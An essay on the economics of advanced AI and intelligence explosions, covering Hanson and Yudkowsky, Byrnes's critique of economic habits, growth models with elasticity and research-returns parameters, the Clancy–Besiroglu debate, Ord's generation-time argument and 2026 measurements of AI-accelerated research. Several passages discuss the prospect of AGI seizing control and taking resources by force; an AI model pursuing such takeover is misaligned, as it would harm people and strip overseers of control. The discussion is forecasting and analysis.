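Hanson later described his disagreement with Yudkowsky and Bostrom as a conflict between the abstractions of economics and those of computing. One of his readers doubted this, writing that economists could easily model a foom, though they would have to make assumptions unusual in their field. Someone could build an economic model with adjustable parameters, and the two sides might accept the model and disagree only about the parameters' values.

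The shrinking doublings are a simple example. They can lead to an explosion, steady growth or a slowdown, depending on just two parameters: how much harder each doubling gets and how much of the work has a fixed speed. Yudkowsky himself proposed something similar in 2013. He wanted each side to write down its assumptions about the returns to better minds, so that researchers could reject any that conflicted with history.

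Even so, agreement on those two parameters wouldn't settle the argument, because they describe how fast progress is, not who makes it. Hanson put the chance that a single AI would suddenly take over the world at less than 1 percent, and he thought Yudkowsky put it at more than 10 percent. Yudkowsky expects AI systems with different designs to have trouble sharing improvements, so one project's gains would stay with that project. After reading the 2013 paper, Hanson said it confirmed that Yudkowsky considered the architecture, or overall design, of a mind very important. Hanson had never thought it mattered that much. An economic model could include a parameter for how easily improvements spread, but the history of human companies may be a poor guide to its value, because they can hire each other's staff and copy each other's products.

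## The view that economics holds but its textbook categories mislead

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, shares Yudkowsky's fear that advanced AI will seize control, but he finds economics more useful than Yudkowsky does. He thinks supply and demand would still explain a lot about an economy with human-level AI, as long as markets and the rule of law survived. In an August 2025 post called "Four ways learning Econ makes people dumber re: future AI", he argues that economics courses teach habits of thought that suit today's economy but would fail in one with human-level AI.

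Byrnes uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a combination of chips, algorithms, electricity and remotely operated robots that can do by itself what ambitious adults do. It could found and run a company, do research, or master an unfamiliar robot after a little practice. He stressed that no such system existed yet and that he was not describing the language models of 2025.

### Four habits

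Economists usually divide the inputs to production into labour, which people supply, and capital, which includes machines and buildings. Byrnes first objects that these words seem to separate humans from everything else, but carry many unspoken assumptions. For example, we expect a machine to wait until somebody finds a use for it. Companies would manufacture and own an AGI as they do a machine, but it would look for work and learn on the job as a person does.

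The word we use for AGI can change our forecast of how fast it will spread. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, and farmers were still ploughing with horses two centuries later, partly because engineers had to redesign the engine for each new use. Someone who thinks of AGI as a machine will expect it to spread about as slowly. But an educated and enterprising immigrant may be useful within months, because she finds an opening and works out how to fill it herself. If an AGI could do that, nobody would have to adapt it to each industry.

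Whether an AI worker counts as property or as something more like a free person can reverse a conclusion about who gets the income. According to Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, labour's share of income falls towards zero in every standard model of automation once automation is advanced enough, because the machines' owners collect what the machines earn. *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, quotes Jones's argument that capital's share would vanish instead if AGI in effect replicates free humans, because capital would become as abundant as air and just as cheap. Jones meant this as a thought experiment.

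Byrnes's second charge concerns equilibrium, the state in which buyers want exactly as much as sellers offer, so the price tends not to change. Students learn to expect every market to reach equilibrium. Byrnes claims that the market for AGI cannot, for reasons given in his trilemma, discussed below. One reader objected that a market can balance at every moment while supply and demand both keep growing, and that economists have long studied such growth. The objection is correct, and Hanson's 1998 model is an example. But Byrnes uses "equilibrium" more broadly, for a process that eventually stops changing.

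His third complaint is that economists use growth in GDP, the total value of what an economy produces, to measure how much the world is changing. If a new technology is cheap and regulation keeps everything else expensive, life could change radically while GDP grows modestly. Suppose people spend 1 percent of their income on software written by AI, and in one year they buy ten times as much of it at a tenth of the price. Statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending, so this adds only 2 to 5 percent to real GDP, depending on how often they update the weights. The Stanford economist Phil Trammell told Epoch AI, a research group, that real GDP is "not a quantity." A reader of Byrnes's post replied that an AGI able to transform the world would have to transform many industries, which would show up in GDP.

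Byrnes considers his last criticism the most important. Economics courses prove that a selfish person does better by trading than by living in isolation. They give less attention to "killing people and taking their stuff", which sometimes benefits that person more than either. People who have watched films about robots, or learned about colonialism, ask what a powerful AI would want and who would have the weapons. Byrnes thinks economics students stop asking these questions once they have learned to call AI capital, because that puts it in the same category as injection-moulding machines, which nobody expects to take over the world.

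### The trilemma

Earlier the same year, Byrnes (2025), in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, set out three principles that history supports well:

- **A. There is no fixed "lump of labour".** When the population grows, wages may dip for a while, but people find new things worth doing and labour keeps its value.
- **B. Goods get cheaper with experience.** When demand for a manufactured good grows, its price may rise for a while, but companies expand production and learn to make it for less.
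- **C. Growth has limits.** The world economy does not keep growing by far more than 100 percent a year.

An AGI is both a worker and a manufactured good, so A and B give opposite forecasts of its price. Suppose people earn $30 an hour for a job that an AI worker could do equally well, and the AI worker's chips, electricity and robot cost $2 an hour. If A holds, AI workers will keep finding valuable things to do, as extra people always have, and will still rent for about $30. If B holds, companies will build more of them until the rent approaches $2, as happened to the copied accountants' wage. The cost would also fall. If it dropped 20 percent with each doubling of the total number built, ten doublings would bring it to about 21 cents. Byrnes guesses that running an AGI would cost well under 10 cents an hour.

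To see how the principles conflict, suppose there are a million AI workers and employers spend just enough to rent them all at $30. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the cost stays at $2. Doubling the number of workers then halves the rent, unless employers find new uses for them and spend more.

| Principle that fails | What happens over three years | AI workers | Hourly rent |
|---|---|---|---|
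| A | Employers find no new uses, so companies build until the profit is gone | 15 million | $2 |
| B | Employers' spending doubles every year, but nobody can build more AI workers | 1 million | $240 |
| C | Spending and the number of AI workers both double every year | 8 million | $30 |

In the last case the rent depends on which grows faster. If companies quadrupled the number of AI workers each year, there would be 64 million after three years, each renting for $3.75. That is still above cost, so companies would have reason to build more. Once AI workers did most of the world's work, the whole economy would double at least once a year.

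Byrnes thinks we should give up principle C. He argues that humans have already been through a slow version of this process, growing from a few thousand to eight billion without running out of useful things to do. But AI workers, unlike people, would not take many years to raise.

One reader expected shortages of resources such as chips and electricity, in which case B would fail. Byrnes replied that companies would redesign their products around whatever was scarce. Nature makes human brains from common ingredients, and a cyanobacterium is in effect a factory that runs on sunlight and can build a copy of itself in a day. These examples show that physics allows such machines, but engineers are far from being able to build them. Byrnes points out that nobody can make an artificial cow that turns grass into milk and more cows, though he expects superintelligence to change that. Until it does,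 the pace of growth depends on how fast people can build chip factories and power stations, which can't be worked out from the trilemma.

Principle A could also fail if nobody wanted so much additional work. One reader pointed out that humans buy things for their own enjoyment and asked how an AI would do that. Byrnes answered that demand can also come from ambitious projects, such as the rockets on which Jeff Bezos spends about $2 billion a year, and that the economy would not collapse if everyone preferred rockets to films. The reader replied that it might, if companies suddenly put all their money into rockets that investors did not expect to be profitable. Demand for AI workers therefore depends partly on who controls the money, whether people or AI systems, and what they want.

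Another reader asked what a "high" or "low" price is measured against. If the economy grew a thousandfold, an hour of AI work could still rent for $30 but be only a thousandth of its former share of world income. So A and B might both be right by different measures. But companies build more AI workers because the rent exceeds the cost, and it does so whichever measure is used.

The rent may also differ between occupations. It might soon drop to $2 in accountancy, which needs no robots, and stay high in plumbing for years. An average over all jobs could then mislead. For example, average hourly pay in the United States jumped during the Covid pandemic largely because the jobs that continued were better paid.

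As with ems, human wages rise and fall with the rent wherever AI workers can fully replace people. A defender of principle A can argue that a good employee still finds a job when a better one lives in the same house. A reader responded that humans would be more like the least capable one percent of workers, who struggle to find any job today. With a hundred AI workers for every person, overall unemployment, counting AI workers, could be about 1 percent even if no human had a job. Byrnes agreed, because he expects the rent to end up low.

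His forecast of explosive growth is in tension with his criticism of GDP, but he can hold both views. The forecast assumes free markets, while in his other example GDP misses the change because regulation holds back the rest of the economy. Holding both views makes his position hard to refute with growth figures.

### Is it the economics or the premise?

One reader called the post uncharitable and thought most of the disagreement was about whether superintelligence is plausible in the next decade or so. Most academics in any field doubt that it is. The reader added that economists' suspicion of grand claims is generally healthy and makes them right more often.

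The economist Hanson disputes the premise. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, he doubts that an AI that was superb at a few things, such as mathematics and coding, would easily learn most other jobs. He imagines a nation that trains its people mainly in mathematics and tries to live by selling mathematical advice, for which world demand is far too small. If Hanson is right, developers will need to do a lot of separate work for each occupation, and AI will spread more like the steam engine than like immigrant workers.

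Byrnes does not object to economists who say that AGI would have extreme consequences but that they don't expect it soon, as long as they admit that they are siding with some AI experts against others. He criticises the economist Daron Acemoglu for assuming, without discussion, that AI will not move far beyond today's language models within ten years. He also does not accept that timing is the main disagreement. He argues that people routinely discuss the climate of 2050 or 2100, and that if they really expected superintelligence within fifty years, it would dominate their view of the future.

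Byrnes's main complaint is that many economists have never considered the possibility of AGI. They know that economies do not behave as an economy with AGI would, so they treat the idea as a contradiction in terms. He thinks they should reason in the other direction and conclude that, if AGI is possible, economies can behave in ways nobody has seen.

Some economists have said much the same. Cunningham (2026), in *Taking AGI Literally*, admits that in two years of work on the economics of AI he never really asked what would happen if computers could do literally everything humans can. One economist commented on Byrnes's post that colleagues understand the possible consequences less well than people picked more or less at random.

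The evidence that economics courses cause this is weaker. Byrnes bases his claim on conversations and on the writing of a few prominent economists, and he concedes that many computer scientists and neuroscientists make the same mistake without having studied capital and labour. An economist who works on advanced AI offers another explanation, that cautious papers are much easier to publish because journal reviewers dislike unfamiliar models. At least one of Byrnes's targets, Tyler Cowen, also seems to have avoided the first habit. A reader quoted him as writing that AI is partly an increase in labour, partly in capital and partly in productivity.

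It has also become harder to say that economists ignore the subject. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2026) edited an NBER volume on it, *The Economics of Transformative AI*. Google DeepMind has a director of AGI economics, Alex Imas. *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) argues that the answer depends on how well AI agents coordinate as well as on what each can do alone. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15 percent a year. Even that scenario falls well short of AGI as Byrnes defines it, and of the growth he expects from AGI.

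### Changing the inputs

Yudkowsky doubts that patterns from human economies will last once minds can improve themselves. Byrnes forecasts explosive growth by applying two of those patterns to the same thing. He keeps the theory but wants economists to change what they put into it.

A professor of economics who welcomed his post has proposed dividing inputs into physical work and information processing instead of people and machines. A courier's legs and van would then fall into the first category, and her navigation software and knowledge of the streets into the second. An AGI with robots could replace all four, and an economist could still ask how much each kind of input adds to output.

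Pascual Restrepo makes computing power the central input in *We Won't be Missed*. He assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work, and finds that wages approach the cost of the computing needed to reproduce what people do. As Fortune (2026) explains, that cost is whatever the computing could earn elsewhere. If reproducing an accountant's hour takes computing that would earn $12 in fusion research, the accountant can earn $12, and may keep her job because the computing is more valuable elsewhere. Her wage therefore depends on whether valuable uses for computing increase faster than the number of computers, as does the rent of Byrnes's AI workers.

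Byrnes analyses that race by assuming that free markets and the rule of law continue, though he calls this assumption highly dubious. He mainly expects AGI to take over, in which case the price of its work would hardly matter.

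## The growth economists' position that models say what would have to be true

Byrnes argued from broad principles that growth would explode. Growth economists who study AI usually build a model instead, work out which parameter values would make growth explode, and treat the actual values as something to measure.

People who give conditional answers can seem to disagree more than they do. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts of AI's effect on world output that range from a few percent over a decade to explosive growth. It attributes the gap largely to the fact that AI researchers expect AGI and most economists don't. Two people who accept the same equations could therefore publish very different forecasts because they disagree about whether AGI is coming.

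Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones use two such models in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. One describes how an economy makes goods by combining many tasks, and the other describes how it makes new ideas.

### Goods made from many tasks

Suppose people do a large number of equally important tasks, and engineers then automate half of them. Let M be the amount of work that goes into each automated task and H the amount that goes into each of the others. Economists often combine them like this:

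output = (½ × M^ρ + ½ × H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If machine work becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to human work, employers raise the ratio of machine to human work by σ percent. The formula assumes that σ stays the same however much of each input employers use.

At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

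output = 1 ÷ (½ ÷ M + ½ ÷ H)

If M and H both start at 1, so does output. If the automated tasks then become free, M can rise without limit while H stays at 1. The term ½ ÷ M shrinks toward zero, and output approaches 1 ÷ ½, or 2. An endless supply of half the things an economy needs only doubles output because the other half is still limited, just as a hospital with free paperwork still needs surgeons.

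Most of that gain comes early. With ten times as much machine work, output is already 1.82. By then the automated tasks' share of income has fallen from 50 percent to 9 percent, because their products have become so cheap. If the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, H doubles and maximum output rises from 2 to 4.

The result depends heavily on σ. This table gives the highest possible output when some tasks become free and the displaced workers stay idle. Output before the change is 1.

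| Elasticity of substitution | Half of tasks free | 90 percent free | 99 percent free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit | no limit |

A forecaster could be certain that machines will do 90 percent of all tasks and still not know whether output will double or grow ten-thousandfold. The economist William Nordhaus had already listed an elasticity above one as a condition for what he called an economic singularity, in which ever cheaper computing makes growth speed up without limit.

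Most economists expect the elasticity to be low. Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics told Mounk, in *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, that his profession thinks in terms of weak links. AI may invent any number of cancer drugs, but each one still has to go through years of trials. He expects a revolution about as big as the industrial one, with faster growth, but less than Silicon Valley predicts.

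Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, think the bottleneck will be checking AI's work. Having an AI agent do a job gets cheaper as computing gets cheaper, but someone still has to check whether the agent did it properly, and human time is limited. They also doubt that AI can take over the checking, since two AI systems may have the same blind spots. If companies respond by using unchecked work, measured output could keep rising while much of it is worth little.

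### Ideas made from ideas

For research, growth economists often use this equation:

new ideas per year = δ × A^φ × L^λ

A is the level of technology, L is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. It is positive if old ideas mainly help researchers find new ones, and negative if earlier researchers have already made the easy discoveries. The exponent λ describes what extra researchers add. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of ideas they find. If it is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers produces only 41 percent more ideas, because they get in each other's way or discover the same things.

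While the researchers are human, their number grows slowly whatever happens to technology. As long as φ is below 1, technology then settles at a steady growth rate of

λ × growth of L ÷ (1 − φ)

With λ at 0.5, φ at 0.6 and research effort growing by 4 percent a year, technology grows by 5 percent a year.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. If better software lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, research effort doubles whenever technology does. L is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

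new ideas per year = constant × A^(φ + λ)

If φ + λ is exactly 1, technology (A) grows at a constant percentage rate. If the sum is below 1, growth gradually slows. If it is above 1, growth keeps speeding up and A becomes infinite on a definite date.

In the example the sum is 1.1, so each doubling of technology takes about 7 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings fit into about 15 years. If φ is 0.4 instead of 0.6, the sum is 0.9 and each doubling takes about 7 percent longer than the one before. Yudkowsky's chip engineers, who finish each doubling in half the time of the last, correspond to a sum of 2.

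We can also write the condition as λ ÷ (1 − φ) > 1. The ratio is one way to measure the returns to research. It is the number of times technology doubles, in the long run, when research effort doubles once.

EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* cites the finding, which Thorstad also used, that keeping Moore's law going takes 18 times as much research as in 1971. That is a little over four doublings of research effort. Chip performance doubled about 21 times over the same period, so each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of performance, well above the one-to-one ratio that an explosion requires.

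Growth can explode even if ideas get much harder to find. Ideas get harder to find whenever φ is below 1, but growth explodes whenever φ is above 1 − λ. If λ is 0.5, both happen for any φ between 0.5 and 1. Anyone who cites falling research productivity against an intelligence explosion has to show that it falls fast enough to prevent one.

Even so, the chip figures don't show that chip progress would explode if AI took over the research. Research consists of tasks too, so the task model's bottlenecks can also limit L. A chip laboratory needs furnaces and test wafers as well as thinking, and AI researchers need computers for their experiments. If these inputs grow more slowly than A, so does L, and the condition φ + λ > 1 no longer guarantees explosive growth. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, extends the model to several linked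 sectors, in which research in one makes research in the others more productive. A sector with poor returns of its own may still be part of an explosion.

### Clancy and Besiroglu

Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, and Tamay Besiroglu, then a researcher at MIT and Epoch AI, used both models in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate that the magazine Asterisk published in June 2023. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's annual rate for at least a decade. That means about 20 percent a year, which Clancy compared to fitting ninety years of progress into ten. If AI could do most or all of the tasks people do, Besiroglu put the chance of such growth at 65 percent and Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent.

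Clancy used a version of the task model in which inventors cannot skip any task, so the elasticity is zero. If machines take over half the tasks of invention, progress is no faster at first, because the other half takes as long as before. Once the displaced inventors have retrained, twice as many people work on each remaining task and progress is twice as fast.

He then showed how automation can continue for a century without speeding up growth. Suppose engineers automate 1 percent of tasks each year, which frees 1 percent more people for each remaining task. If inventions get harder, so that each task needs 1 percent more hours every year, the two effects cancel and growth stays at 2 percent. Clancy thinks something like this happened in the twentieth century. Growth could explode only if automation sped up greatly or reached every task.

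If difficulty rises by 1 percent for every 2 percent of growth, growth in this model settles at about twice the rate at which engineers automate the remaining tasks. For growth to reach 20 percent a year, automation would have to speed up until engineers were automating about a tenth of the remaining tasks every year.

Besiroglu thought that was quite possible. Like Byrnes, he expected that an AI able to do whatever a person can would spread without the slow reorganisation that earlier machines required. It could take over many tasks at once, and companies could add computing power as fast as they could pay for it. He also rejected an elasticity of zero. If AI did 75 percent of tasks, he reckoned, matching a doubling of all human effort might take ten times as many digital workers, which companies could easily supply. His figure is cautious, since it implies an elasticity of about 0.34. At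 0.5, three times as many would be enough.

Besiroglu argued that output could rise by a factor of ten to a hundred even if a quarter of all tasks were still done by humans. The task model supports the lower end of this range. At an elasticity of 0.5, making three-quarters of tasks free multiplies output by four, and moving all workers to the remaining quarter multiplies it by four again. A sixteenfold rise is growth of about 20 percent a year if it takes 15 years, but less than 3 percent a year if it takes a century. Besiroglu therefore told Clancy that bottlenecks were not enough, and that Clancy also had to show that automation would be slow.

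Clancy answered with a long list of things that might slow explosive growth. Crops need time to grow and diseases need time to progress. Many professions require a licence, and people want to see other people on stage. A robot apprentice may learn no faster than a human one if the job itself produces the data. Some cleverness is wasted from society's point of view, as when rival advertisers or political parties use it against each other. He doubted that any one of these would prevent explosive growth, but thought together they might.

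Besiroglu replied that laboratories could launch a hundred different rockets at once instead of one a year, and that simulations could replace some experiments. He would consider a scarce resource a serious obstacle only if it was vital, had no substitute even with advanced technology, and could not be increased tenfold. This is a reasonable test for rare metals, but it doesn't address Clancy's point that many small obstacles can add up.

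Besiroglu also expected investors to aim their research at whatever was holding growth back. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, similarly criticizes a recent task model in which new ideas help every task equally. Clancy accepted that research follows profit but pointed out that it always has. Rising wages made automating the remaining jobs ever more attractive throughout the twentieth century, but growth did not speed up.

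History supports Clancy as long as automation stays partial. It is not evidence against explosive growth after full automation, because nobody has ever automated every research task. Clancy agreed that machines able to do everything would set off the feedback, so on that point he and Besiroglu disagreed mainly about whether such machines would be built.

### A simplification that stops being harmless

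Economists have to simplify, and they try to choose simplifications that make little difference to the result. Clancy warned more broadly that if someone takes a model far from the setting it was built for, "one of those simplifications might no longer be innocuous".

In the task model, for example, suppose one economist believes the elasticity is 0.5 and another believes it is 0.8. Machines do half the tasks. If the work they do increases by 10 percent, the first economist predicts that output will rise by 4.8 percent and the second by 4.9 percent, a difference too small to detect in national accounts. If machine work doubles, they predict increases of 33 and 39 percent. If it becomes free, the first predicts that output will double and the second that it will rise sixteenfold. Both also assume that the elasticity stays constant, which may be nearly true for small changes but badly wrong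 for large ones.

Clancy was therefore willing to say that advanced AI would speed up growth, but not by how much. He saw the same issue in how powerful AI itself would be. If we could work out what happens far outside our data by pure reasoning, machines that reason far better than we do would be enormously powerful. If we can't, they may change the world more slowly than either optimists or pessimists expect.

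Besiroglu thought a sharp acceleration was less strange than Clancy suggested, since farming and industry had each brought one. By the end he considered any estimate from 25 to 75 percent reasonable. Clancy proposed that they meet again once income per person had tripled, which would take 55 years at 2 percent growth and six years at 20 percent.

### The time each round takes

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), Toby Ord of Oxford University questions the research equation itself. He notes that raising A to a power is a convenient choice, and that any exponent above 1 makes A reach infinity in a finite time. If the rate of progress is instead proportional to A × log A, growth still speeds up for ever, but A never reaches infinity. This could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as their number grew.

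His main argument concerns the time one round of improvement takes, which he calls the generation time. An AI system has to design its successor and train it before the successor can do any research. If each round takes at least three months, there can be at most four rounds a year. A finite number of finite improvements cannot add up to infinity, however large each one is.

Ord proves that capability becomes infinite in finite time only if the generation time, meaning the length of each round of improvement, falls towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. The size of the improvement in each round matters much less. If the generation time of round n shrinks in proportion to 1/n, capability stays finite at all times, even if each round multiplies it by a huge and growing factor. If the generation time shrinks slightly faster, in proportion to 1/n^1.01,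 even small and shrinking gains are enough to make capability infinite.

He doubts that anyone can get the generation time close to zero. Designing a new chip-making process takes decades, and training a better model takes months. An agent can rewrite its own supporting software in seconds, but he expects such improvements to run out unless the model changes too. So he expects growth to speed up while AI replaces people in the loop, then continue at a fast but steady percentage rate, and finally level off.

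This narrows the gap between Yudkowsky's growth curve and Hanson's, since Hanson also forecasts a jump to a faster steady rate. Ord points out that it offers little comfort about safety. If AI research ran at ten times its present speed, even with no change in the shape of the curve, a decade's progress would take a year. Besiroglu and Clancy's definition of explosive growth also doesn't require infinite growth.

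Ord also explains why measurements may not settle whether growth reaches infinity. The answer depends on the whole curve, including the part nobody has seen. Capability that grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after would look like an explosion, but it would never reach infinity if that pattern continued. The choice of scale can also mislead, because an agent that merely reaches 100 percent accuracy has an infinite time between failures.

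### What researchers measured in 2026

The economist Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion reports an estimate by Garicano and Google DeepMind's Alex Imas. They found that AI progress has sped up but that each further unit of it has required more research spending. They fitted a model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This suggests that φ is below 1 and makes an explosion less likely, but as with chips, it doesn't show that φ + λ is below 1.

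METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying AI research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's rough guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

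METR's findings and those of Garicano and Imas could both be right. METR measured the speed of progress, while Garicano and Imas measured how much research effort each step took. If research effort grows fast enough, progress speeds up even as ideas get harder to find.

METR named several weaknesses of its estimate. The index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that publishing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. METR saw no major obstacle to further acceleration over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about obstacles several times and had little confidence in that conclusion.

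We can also learn little about λ from the acceleration without a measure of how much research effort has grown. Anthropic staff who used its best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. If they were right and progress only doubled, λ would be about 0.28. If their effective effort rose fourfold and progress still doubled, λ would be 0.5. The effect of φ would show up only later, in how quickly the gain wore off.

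In a note, METR researcher Kwa (2026) tries to infer research effort from code. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Suppose they used to spend half their time coding, and that research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Then even instant coding would let them do only twice as much of both, so they would need at most twice as much code.

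Since they merged eight times as much code, either code can partly replace other work or much of the new code is worth little. Kwa assumed that the code was as good as before and concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree. A comment accompanying Kwa's note raises the possibility that teams test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

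OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, however, publishes the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it has since dropped below 0.8.

Progress on this measure has been very uneven. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and has fallen a long way since. The acceleration looks large because of those slow years, but OpenAI's models improved a great deal during them through later stages of training, which this measure leaves out. Mowshowitz also mentions, but doubts, Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.

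The causes also seem to differ from those at Anthropic. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI credits the steep fall in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation. If so, most of this acceleration is not evidence that AI is speeding up AI research.

### Assistants and researchers

AI looks less impressive when it works without people. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which METR compared how much AI agents and human researchers have to spend for the same improvement. Volunteers had already cut the time needed to train a small language model from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 on each further 1 percent gain in speed. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training further, and the best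 two achieved gains of about 1 and 1.5 percent. AI was more cost-effective than people only on budgets below a threshold, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model.

This result is compatible with the acceleration at Anthropic, where people still direct the research and mostly use AI as an assistant. A good assistant can double a researcher's output without being able to do the researcher's job. But the research equation with L proportional to A describes AI doing the whole job. The Anthropic figures measure people and AI working together, and METR's test of AI alone suggests that the people are still needed.

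Ramez Naam, a technology forecaster and novelist, argues that adding more AI agents won't solve this. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he finds that agents working in parallel solve many problems faster, but that the benefit on harder problems shrinks quickly and may stop. If λ were 0.1, a thousand times as many agents would only double the rate of progress. If λ were 0.5, the rate would rise about 32-fold. Naam acknowledges that there have been few experiments.

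Estimates of the whole feedback loop fall on both sides of the threshold. Forethought concluded in March 2025 that feedback could overcome diminishing returns in AI software. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam calculates that the loop would need to be five to ten times as strong just to sustain itself. Ord's warning applies to both estimates, because close to the threshold a small error in a parameter changes the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown.

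In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, Hanson lists other explanations for the apparent acceleration in METR's result, including a one-time jump, companies training for the benchmarks, and a shift of computing towards reinforcement learning. He would also expect the total paid to programmers to have risen noticeably if AI had made them much more productive, and it hasn't. This evidence is useful because it doesn't come from AI companies, but what it shows depends on demand for software. If the elasticity is below one, as in the task model, the total paid for a kind of work can fall as that work becomes more productive.

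### Estimates from the wrong researchers

The models have improved the argument. When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in 2008, Hanson pointed to past growth modes and Yudkowsky to the causes of intelligence, and neither could say what measurement would prove him wrong. Garicano and Forethought disagree about quantities that both can try to estimate. If AI systems take over more of the research and computing for experiments grows as before, but each doubling of capability still takes longer than the last, those who expect an explosion will have to lower their estimates.

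But the forecast needs the parameters of research by AI, and nearly all the estimates come from research by people or by people with AI assistants. For example, λ is below 1 in human laboratories partly because people duplicate each other's work and spend time in meetings. Copies of one AI system might share everything they learn, which would raise λ, or all have the same bad ideas, which would lower it. Extra computing power can also be used to make AI researchers faster instead of adding more of them, and as Yudkowsky argued, speed doesn't cause the same duplication. Economists who estimate λ from the number of human researchers have no data on these effects.

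The parameter φ has a similar problem, because human researchers have concentrated on problems that suit human minds, and what they found easy or difficult may be a poor guide to what AI will. An AI might try thousands of tedious variations that no person would try, and make rapid progress until those ran out, so φ would look high for a while and then low.

Even the units of A are uncertain. The equation turns A into research effort, so A has to measure how much research a given amount of computing can do. Benchmark scores and pretraining loss don't measure that. A model with twice the points on Anthropic's index may not be equivalent to twice as many researchers, so nobody can put METR's 1.9 directly into the equation.

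Some of the missing data could be collected soon. A laboratory could give the same open research problem to groups of ten, a hundred and a thousand AI agents, without human help, and compare their progress to estimate λ for AI researchers. Ord suggests that governments require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. If those times stop falling while AI does an increasing share of the work, his model rules out growth to infinity in finite time, though growth could still be very fast.

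## Which economic regularities survive a change of agents

Economists estimated λ and φ from human researchers, and nearly everything else in their textbooks from human shoppers, workers and savers. Some of those findings depend on how people think, and a forecaster would have to measure them again for emulated or artificial minds. Others follow from budgets, bankruptcy or the rules of an auction, and should hold for almost any mind that faces the same limits.

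### When expectations change

Yudkowsky supported his argument about Moore's law with the Lucas critique of 1976. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas attacked the large statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies. Most of them included the Phillips curve's trade-off between inflation and unemployment. The models forecast the next few quarters well, and Lucas accepted that they would improve, but he argued that this success was no evidence about what would happen under a new policy.

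His example concerns sellers in many separate markets. A baker sees the price of bread rise but can't tell whether people want more bread or whether all prices are going up. She should bake more in the first case and carry on as before in the second. She has to guess, and she guesses from experience. Averaged over all sellers, the result is

output above trend = θ × β × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

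Here β measures how strongly sellers respond when they think their own product is fetching a better price. The share of a price surprise that they put down to their own market is θ. It is large when individual prices vary a lot and the general price level is steady:

θ = variance of individual prices ÷ (variance of individual prices + variance of the general price level)

Suppose β is 1, the two variances are 4 and 1, and everyone expects inflation of 2 percent. Then θ is 0.8. In the last row of the table, erratic policy has raised the variance of the general price level from 1 to 12.

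| What the central bank does | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | θ | Output above trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lets inflation rise for one year | 2% | 4% | 0.8 | 1.6% |
| Keeps it there until everyone expects it | 4% | 4% | 0.8 | 0 |
| Makes inflation erratic, then springs a surprise | 4% | 6% | 0.25 | 0.5% |

An economist with data from before the change would find that each extra point of inflation comes with 0.8 percent more output. A government that raised inflation to increase output would gain nothing once people came to expect it. Expectations can also matter a great deal for investment. In a simple model, Lucas calculated that a tax credit firms expect to be brief could raise investment about seven times as much as one they expect to last, because firms hurry to use the brief credit before it ends.

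A relationship that could shift under a new policy doesn't always do so. In *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Blanchard studied the United States after the Federal Reserve changed its policy in October 1979. He found little evidence that the change directly affected the Phillips curve, at least until 1982, but substantial evidence that it directly affected the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates.

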